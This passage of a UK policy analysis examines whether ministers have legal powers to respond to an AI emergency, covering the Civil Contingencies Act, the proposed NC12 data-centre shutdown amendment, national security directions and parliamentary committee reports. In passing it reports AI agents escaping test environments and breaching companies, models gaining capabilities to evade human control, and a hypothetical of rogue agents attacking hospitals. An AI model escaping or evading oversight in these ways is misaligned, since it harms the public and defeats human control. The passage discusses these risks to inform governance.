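Part 2 would let ministers do most of what the Centre wants during a crisis, so the claim that the government lacks the powers to intervene is too sweeping if it means powers of any kind. But Part 2 would not help them beforehand, because a duty to report incidents and a programme of exercises have to exist before the emergency, and temporary regulations cannot supply either.

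Shaffer Shane's comments to TIME suggest a narrower and stronger argument. Shaffer Shane warned that officials who needed to act within hours might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything", and criticised reliance on "20- or 50 year-old legislation". Shaffer Shane did not name a statute, and neither TIME nor Gevao mentions the 2004 Act, but the worked example supports the concern that existing powers might not work. The Cabinet Office's preference for sector-specific laws also supports it, since no such law exists for AI.

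If a dedicated law copied the weaker checks of the Public Health Act 1984, ministers could act faster, but Parliament would lose much of the control it has under Part 2.

The Centre's approach also accepts considerable risk. TIME contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates models directly and has angered American companies and officials. Shaffer Shane said emergency preparedness means accepting that there will be "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". People who want the government to prevent such deployments will find this too modest. But even strict regulation could fail, and a government would then need a plan for the consequences.

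On 3 February 2026 the Centre published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, a day after introducing a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory", according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its instructions and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The Observatory is meant to detect and analyse worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world. This is relevant to anticipation because ministers in the worked example first learn of the problem when hospitals fail, and earlier reports of agents ignoring their instructions might have given some warning.

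### AI in the government's risk planning

Later that month Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The register is the public version of the government's assessment of the main risks to the country. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition describes AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jarvis added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control.

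This shows that officials had considered the danger, but classifying it as a chronic risk is of limited use to emergency planners. A hospital or Local Resilience Forum (LRF) needs a scenario that sets out which systems fail, for how long, and what else stops working. Ministers could supply one under the 2005 Regulations without a new law.

DSIT, the department that kept the AI register, is also being abolished. Andy Burnham announced this in his first week as Prime Minister, and the department's work is passing to other parts of government, as RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* describes. Any confusion about which department now leads on AI would repeat the uncertainty in 2020 about who was in charge.

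A separate question asked how the government co-ordinated its preparations for loss of control. In a reply dated 5 March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the government's AI Security Institute. According to the House of Lords Library, the institute had reported in December 2025 that models were improving in some of the capabilities they would need to evade human control. In a similarly worded answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the government cited up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems in line with people's goals.

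Such research might make an emergency less likely, but it does not establish who would contact the data centres during one. The second answer also includes a promise to legislate where there is evidence of "serious gaps". This standard is sensible but hard to meet without a duty to report incidents, because companies hold much of the evidence and ministers would be relying on them to volunteer it.

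### The 2027 review and the Lords committee

The government's review of the 2004 Act, due by March 2027, is an obvious opportunity to address some of this. In its call for views, the Cabinet Office said it was particularly interested in possible extensions to the Act. It did not mention AI in its questions about the definition of an emergency, the list of responders, infrastructure and the triple lock. The infrastructure section gives cyber criminals, terrorists, floods and storms as examples of threats.

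The Cabinet Office nevertheless asked several questions that could apply to AI: whether the definition of an emergency is right, whether more bodies should become responders, and whether the Act should cover more operators of critical infrastructure. Data centre operators are obvious candidates. Ministers could add them to Category 2 by order, as they added the Met Office in 2023. The operators would then have to share information and co-operate with local planners, and would have contacts before a crisis. Ministers would still need Part 2 or another law to make an operator disconnect a customer.

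Most of the review's new ideas concern local leadership. The Cabinet Office asked what mayors should do in an emergency, and how LRFs should adapt as the government reduces the number of police forces. Ministers are also testing the idea of local chief resilience officers, and the results will inform the review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th April 2026* (2026). These changes could help with the effects of an AI incident. In the worked example, LRFs would help organise patient care and support for people who could not buy food. But LRFs often rely on help from their neighbours, and a failure of national systems could affect them all at once.

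The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, is more critical of the present system. It says the government appears "complacent" and that existing plans deal with single emergencies, when several could strike together or set one another off. The report's summary mentions AI only once, in a remark by the head of MI5 that it is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber-attacks to biological weapons. The remark is about AI making familiar threats worse, and the summary leaves out the possibility that an AI system could cause an emergency without anyone intending it.

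Its recommendations could still apply to AI. In *Are we ready?*, a consultant's commentary on the report, Williams (2026) says that emerging risks should go into national risk assessments, plans and exercises. That would be a reason to give Mohamed the loss-of-control scenarios he asked about. The committee also wants a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, which might help when an incident spans health, finance and technology.

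The committee recommends giving local resilience forums (LRFs) statutory status, clear responsibilities and sustainable funding, and creating regional centres to connect them with national government, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The law already requires responders to hold a forum, so the main change would be to give the forum itself a firmer legal position. Regional centres could help in a nationwide AI incident, when dozens of forums might otherwise send the same questions to national government. Neither reform would give local responders any power over an AI company.

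*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee also thinks the government's legislative programme is "not keeping pace" with the problems it found, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is useful but limited in scope. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the report carefully and was already working with local, regional and national bodies.

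The recommendation most relevant to the worked example is a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests. If Parliament applied this duty to AI companies and data centres, they would have to find out in advance what they could disconnect, how quickly, and which hospitals or banks would lose service.

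## Proposed AI emergency powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Supporters of AI emergency powers have tried to add them to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) regime, the cyber security rules for essential services such as drinking water, transport, energy, health and digital infrastructure. It would extend those rules to data centres and to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* puts the threshold for data centres at one megawatt of capacity, or ten megawatts for a site a business runs for its own use. Banking and AI development are not among the regulated sectors.

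Labour MP Alex Sobel, who told the Commons that Britain could not "pull the plug" on an AI cyber-attack, proposed the best-known amendment, new clause 12 (NC12). It would give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. The press called this a "kill switch", as in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. By 3 June 2026, before the Commons had considered the clause, eleven other MPs had signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent, Iqbal Mohamed.

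### How NC12 would work

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would provide that ministers "may" create the shutdown power later by regulations, so a government that opposed the power could choose not to. The main duty that would apply regardless is to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including attacks by hostile states and the development of "superintelligent AI".

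If ministers did make the regulations, one of them could order a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a "security or operational compromise" of one or more relevant network and information systems;
- an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously; and
- the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's defence, security or intelligence capabilities, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

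In the earlier example of AI agents attacking hospitals and card payments, the hospital failures would probably meet the first and third conditions. The payment failures alone might not, because banks are outside the NIS regime. The minister would also need evidence that AI was involved, which the 2004 Act does not require. That difference could matter in the first hours of an attack.

The duties to prepare may be more valuable than the shutdown power. The regulations would have to make data centre operators install the equipment they need to carry out an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Emergency regulations would come too late to impose most of these duties.

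Breaking one of these duties would be an offence. Ministers could also take powers to close premises, turn off systems or do anything else necessary to control the risk if they reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence or was about to. The offence covers the duties to prepare but does not expressly cover disobeying a shutdown order, so an operator that installed all the equipment and then refused to use it might not be committing an offence. But the list of duties is open-ended, so ministers could add a duty to obey orders when they wrote the regulations.

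### Safeguards

A minister who ordered a shutdown would have seven days to report to Parliament with reasons, and would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Unlike emergency regulations, the order would not need the approval of either House and would not expire. NC12 contains no express test of necessity or proportionality, although the Human Rights Act and the ordinary rules of judicial review would still apply.

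There is a reasonable case for lighter parliamentary control. Emergency regulations can override almost any statute, whereas a shutdown order would apply only to data centres and the AI systems they run. A vote several days later would also often come after the most dangerous period. The lack of a time limit is harder to justify. An operator could not reopen until it had completed the required review, so a data centre might stay shut for weeks without anyone having to decide again that the closure was needed. Even a written direction to a council under Part 1 of the 2004 Act lapses after 21 days.

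The clause gives the High Court wide powers to confirm, change or cancel what a minister has required, and to award compensation. But the right to apply to the court under this clause covers only the enforcement powers, not the original order. An operator that made officials come in and turn off its machines could use it, while one that obeyed at once would apparently have to seek judicial review. Extending the right to cover the original order would remove an incentive to resist.

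### What NC12 would miss

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, saying they would stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". NC12's wording would only partly achieve that, because it covers future catastrophes but requires a compromise that already exists. A minister could act if agents had broken into one IT supplier and were likely to reach hospitals next, but not if officials had only a credible warning that a system was about to attack. Adding "or the threat of such a compromise" would let the minister act on such a warning.

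The definition of "used or deployed" is a bigger problem because it covers only AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model still in training, or one its developer uses only internally, would probably fall outside it. Yet ITPro notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI agents escaped from test environments and breached other companies, and these incidents helped prompt calls for a kill switch. A criminal's private copy of a model, running on rented machines in Britain, might also fall outside the definition. The narrow definition may be an oversight, since the duties to prepare do apply to data centres used for training.

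### The directions already in the Bill

The Bill already contained a power that overlaps with Sobel's. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, updated in March 2026, a minister could order a regulated organisation to take or refrain from specified actions. The minister would have to judge that a compromise of the organisation's systems, "or the threat of such a compromise", created a risk to national security, and that the order was necessary and proportionate. Data centres would become regulated, so ministers could arguably use this power to make a data centre disconnect a customer or switch off an AI system.

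The table compares the three powers.

| | Emergency regulations | Shutdown orders under NC12 | National security directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An emergency that has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | An existing compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | An actual or threatened compromise that puts national security at risk |
| **Necessity and proportionality** | Both required | No express test | Both required |
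| **Who must obey** | Potentially anyone in the area covered | Data centre operators | Organisations regulated under the Bill |
| **Parliament** | Both Houses must approve within seven days of laying | Report within seven days and steps towards a debate | Copy laid before Parliament, with exceptions |
| **Expiry** | 30 days, but renewable | None | None in the government's outline |
| **Maximum penalty** | Three months in prison and a fine | Not set in the clause | For a company, £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher |

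The penalties for defying a national security direction would be far more likely to influence a large company than those under emergency regulations. A company could be fined up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. When calculating the maximum fine, the government intends to presume that only the turnover of the organisation receiving the direction counts, with rules on when to include the rest of its group. A small British subsidiary of a large American company might therefore face the £17 million maximum rather than a much larger one based on the whole group's turnover.

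Parliament would have less control over these directions than over emergency regulations. Ministers could withhold the text from Parliament on grounds of national security, or if publication would unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. They would normally have to consult the organisation first, but not if consultation would be contrary to national security. The organisation could seek judicial review.

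NC12 would still add something, because national security directions would not guarantee that a data centre had practised a shutdown or had the equipment to carry one out. The outline provides for inspections and fines, but does not provide for officials to turn off the machines of an operator that refuses. People could also dispute whether a purely accidental failure was a matter of national security, although ministers would have a good case that it was if hospitals were failing across the country.

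### Why ministers rejected a kill switch

In September 2026 the Cabinet Office opposed the shutdown proposals, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Its spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, also reports the view of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that switching off access in an emergency would "do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

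The objection is right about territory. Servers abroad would keep running, and an AI company might be able to move its service to them after a shutdown in Britain. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A shutdown switch in Britain would be almost useless against a hostile superintelligence under development in another country.

But not every AI emergency would be like that one. In the rogue agents example, some of the agents are running on machines in Britain, and stopping those would at least reduce the attack. Ministers could also use the Bill's own directions to make British hospitals or power companies disconnect from a dangerous service, wherever its servers were. That would not stop the AI system, and a hospital that relied on the service would suffer, but it could give ministers more time to respond. The government can hardly argue that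 domestic powers are pointless while asking Parliament for one that could have much the same effect.

Sobel has separately proposed a ban on superintelligence, to address a danger that a kill switch cannot. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the proposal. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

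### The October amendment: investigating incidents

Ministers were more willing to strengthen their powers to find out what had happened. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering changes to the Bill to deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The possible changes included ways to identify and report near misses, reduce risks that AI creates across several organisations, and learn from incidents.

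The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer anywhere in the world as a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

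These powers would address a weakness, because officials could look for evidence of dangerous failures themselves instead of relying on companies to volunteer it. A company that had already dealt with inspectors might also respond faster in a crisis. But even if officials learned exactly how an AI agent had escaped, they would still need another law to make its owner switch it off.

#### Ministerial discretion

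Smith objects that ministers tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it. This criticism is fair, because the government had promised to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators affected, yet it tabled the clause seven days after saying it was still considering what to do. Leaving the details to secondary legislation allows more time for consultation, but Parliament normally cannot amend such legislation.

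The breadth of the clause is easier to defend, because AI systems change quickly and a statute that listed the permitted tests would soon be out of date. Ministers could answer much of the criticism by writing limits into the Bill, such as requiring inspections to be proportionate and requiring regular reports to Parliament on their use.

#### Dependence on foreign providers

Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for cyber defence, and that regulation could delay access to them. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

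The risk is real, but these figures are weak evidence about the effect of emergency powers. Britain had no law specifically for frontier AI, so the 7% must result from other rules or companies' own commercial choices. A shutdown power that ministers never used would also affect a company's launch plans less than routine inspections or compulsory testing. Its main everyday cost would be the equipment and exercises required of data centres.

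Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on foreign technology. He told ITPro that a kill switch was a necessary safeguard, but that this dependence already gives other governments and overseas companies "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. He wants public bodies to buy from British suppliers first, which would benefit his own company. Still, British-owned servers would be easier for ministers to reach, and a hospital with a second supplier could cope better with a shutdown, though neither would help much if the only good models still came from abroad.

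### Planning the response to an agent incident

In the 12 October statement, Narayan also announced work on a specialist capability to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are helping to develop the plans. The aims are to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that a major agent incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

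Narayan called this the government's "first steps", and the government had not published details of who would take charge or which legal powers they would use. The statement did not mention Local Resilience Forums. Specialists might be able to trace and contain an agent, but the forums' members would have to deal with the effects on the public, so the plan would need to include them from the start.

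Prime Minister Burnham's abolition of the technology department has made it urgent to settle who is in charge. AI policy went to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. James Morris, head of the cyber think tank CSBR, warned that the change could stall the Bill. It could also slow the response to an incident, since both departments would be responsible if an AI agent broke into hospital systems. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister and may help settle policy disputes, but a crisis would need one minister with clear authority to give orders.

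The same statement said that officials in two pilot programmes had already used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. Fixing such weaknesses would make it harder for an AI agent to spread through public services, whether or not ministers could shut it down.

### The missing power to halt deployment

In November 2026, a month after the government tabled its amendment, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to "restrict or halt deployment" separately from the lack of compulsory incident reporting and the lack of a legal right to examine models. Chris Bloore, a member of the committee, had also signed NC12.

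A power to halt deployment would be broader than a kill switch. It could let the authorities stop a company from releasing a model, or make it withdraw one, because the evidence of safety was inadequate, without waiting for a compromise or a catastrophe. Acting before release is particularly important for "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can download and run, because no one can recall the copies afterwards.

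For now, the government relies on companies to make that decision. In the Cabinet Office's October announcement, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The committee points out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee action when a company and the public authorities disagree about safety. The AI Security Institute can test a model and warn its developer, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a delay.

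The committee asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The Bill makes this explanation more urgent, because it would add another set of powers without settling when ministers should use them instead of emergency regulations. The Bill was still in the House of Lords in October 2026, and passing it would not bring the new powers into effect immediately. The national security directions and the government's AI clause both depend on secondary legislation, as would Sobel's shutdown power. If a severe AI incident happened before the new powers took effect, ministers would have to rely on Part 2 of the 2004 Act and any older laws that applied.
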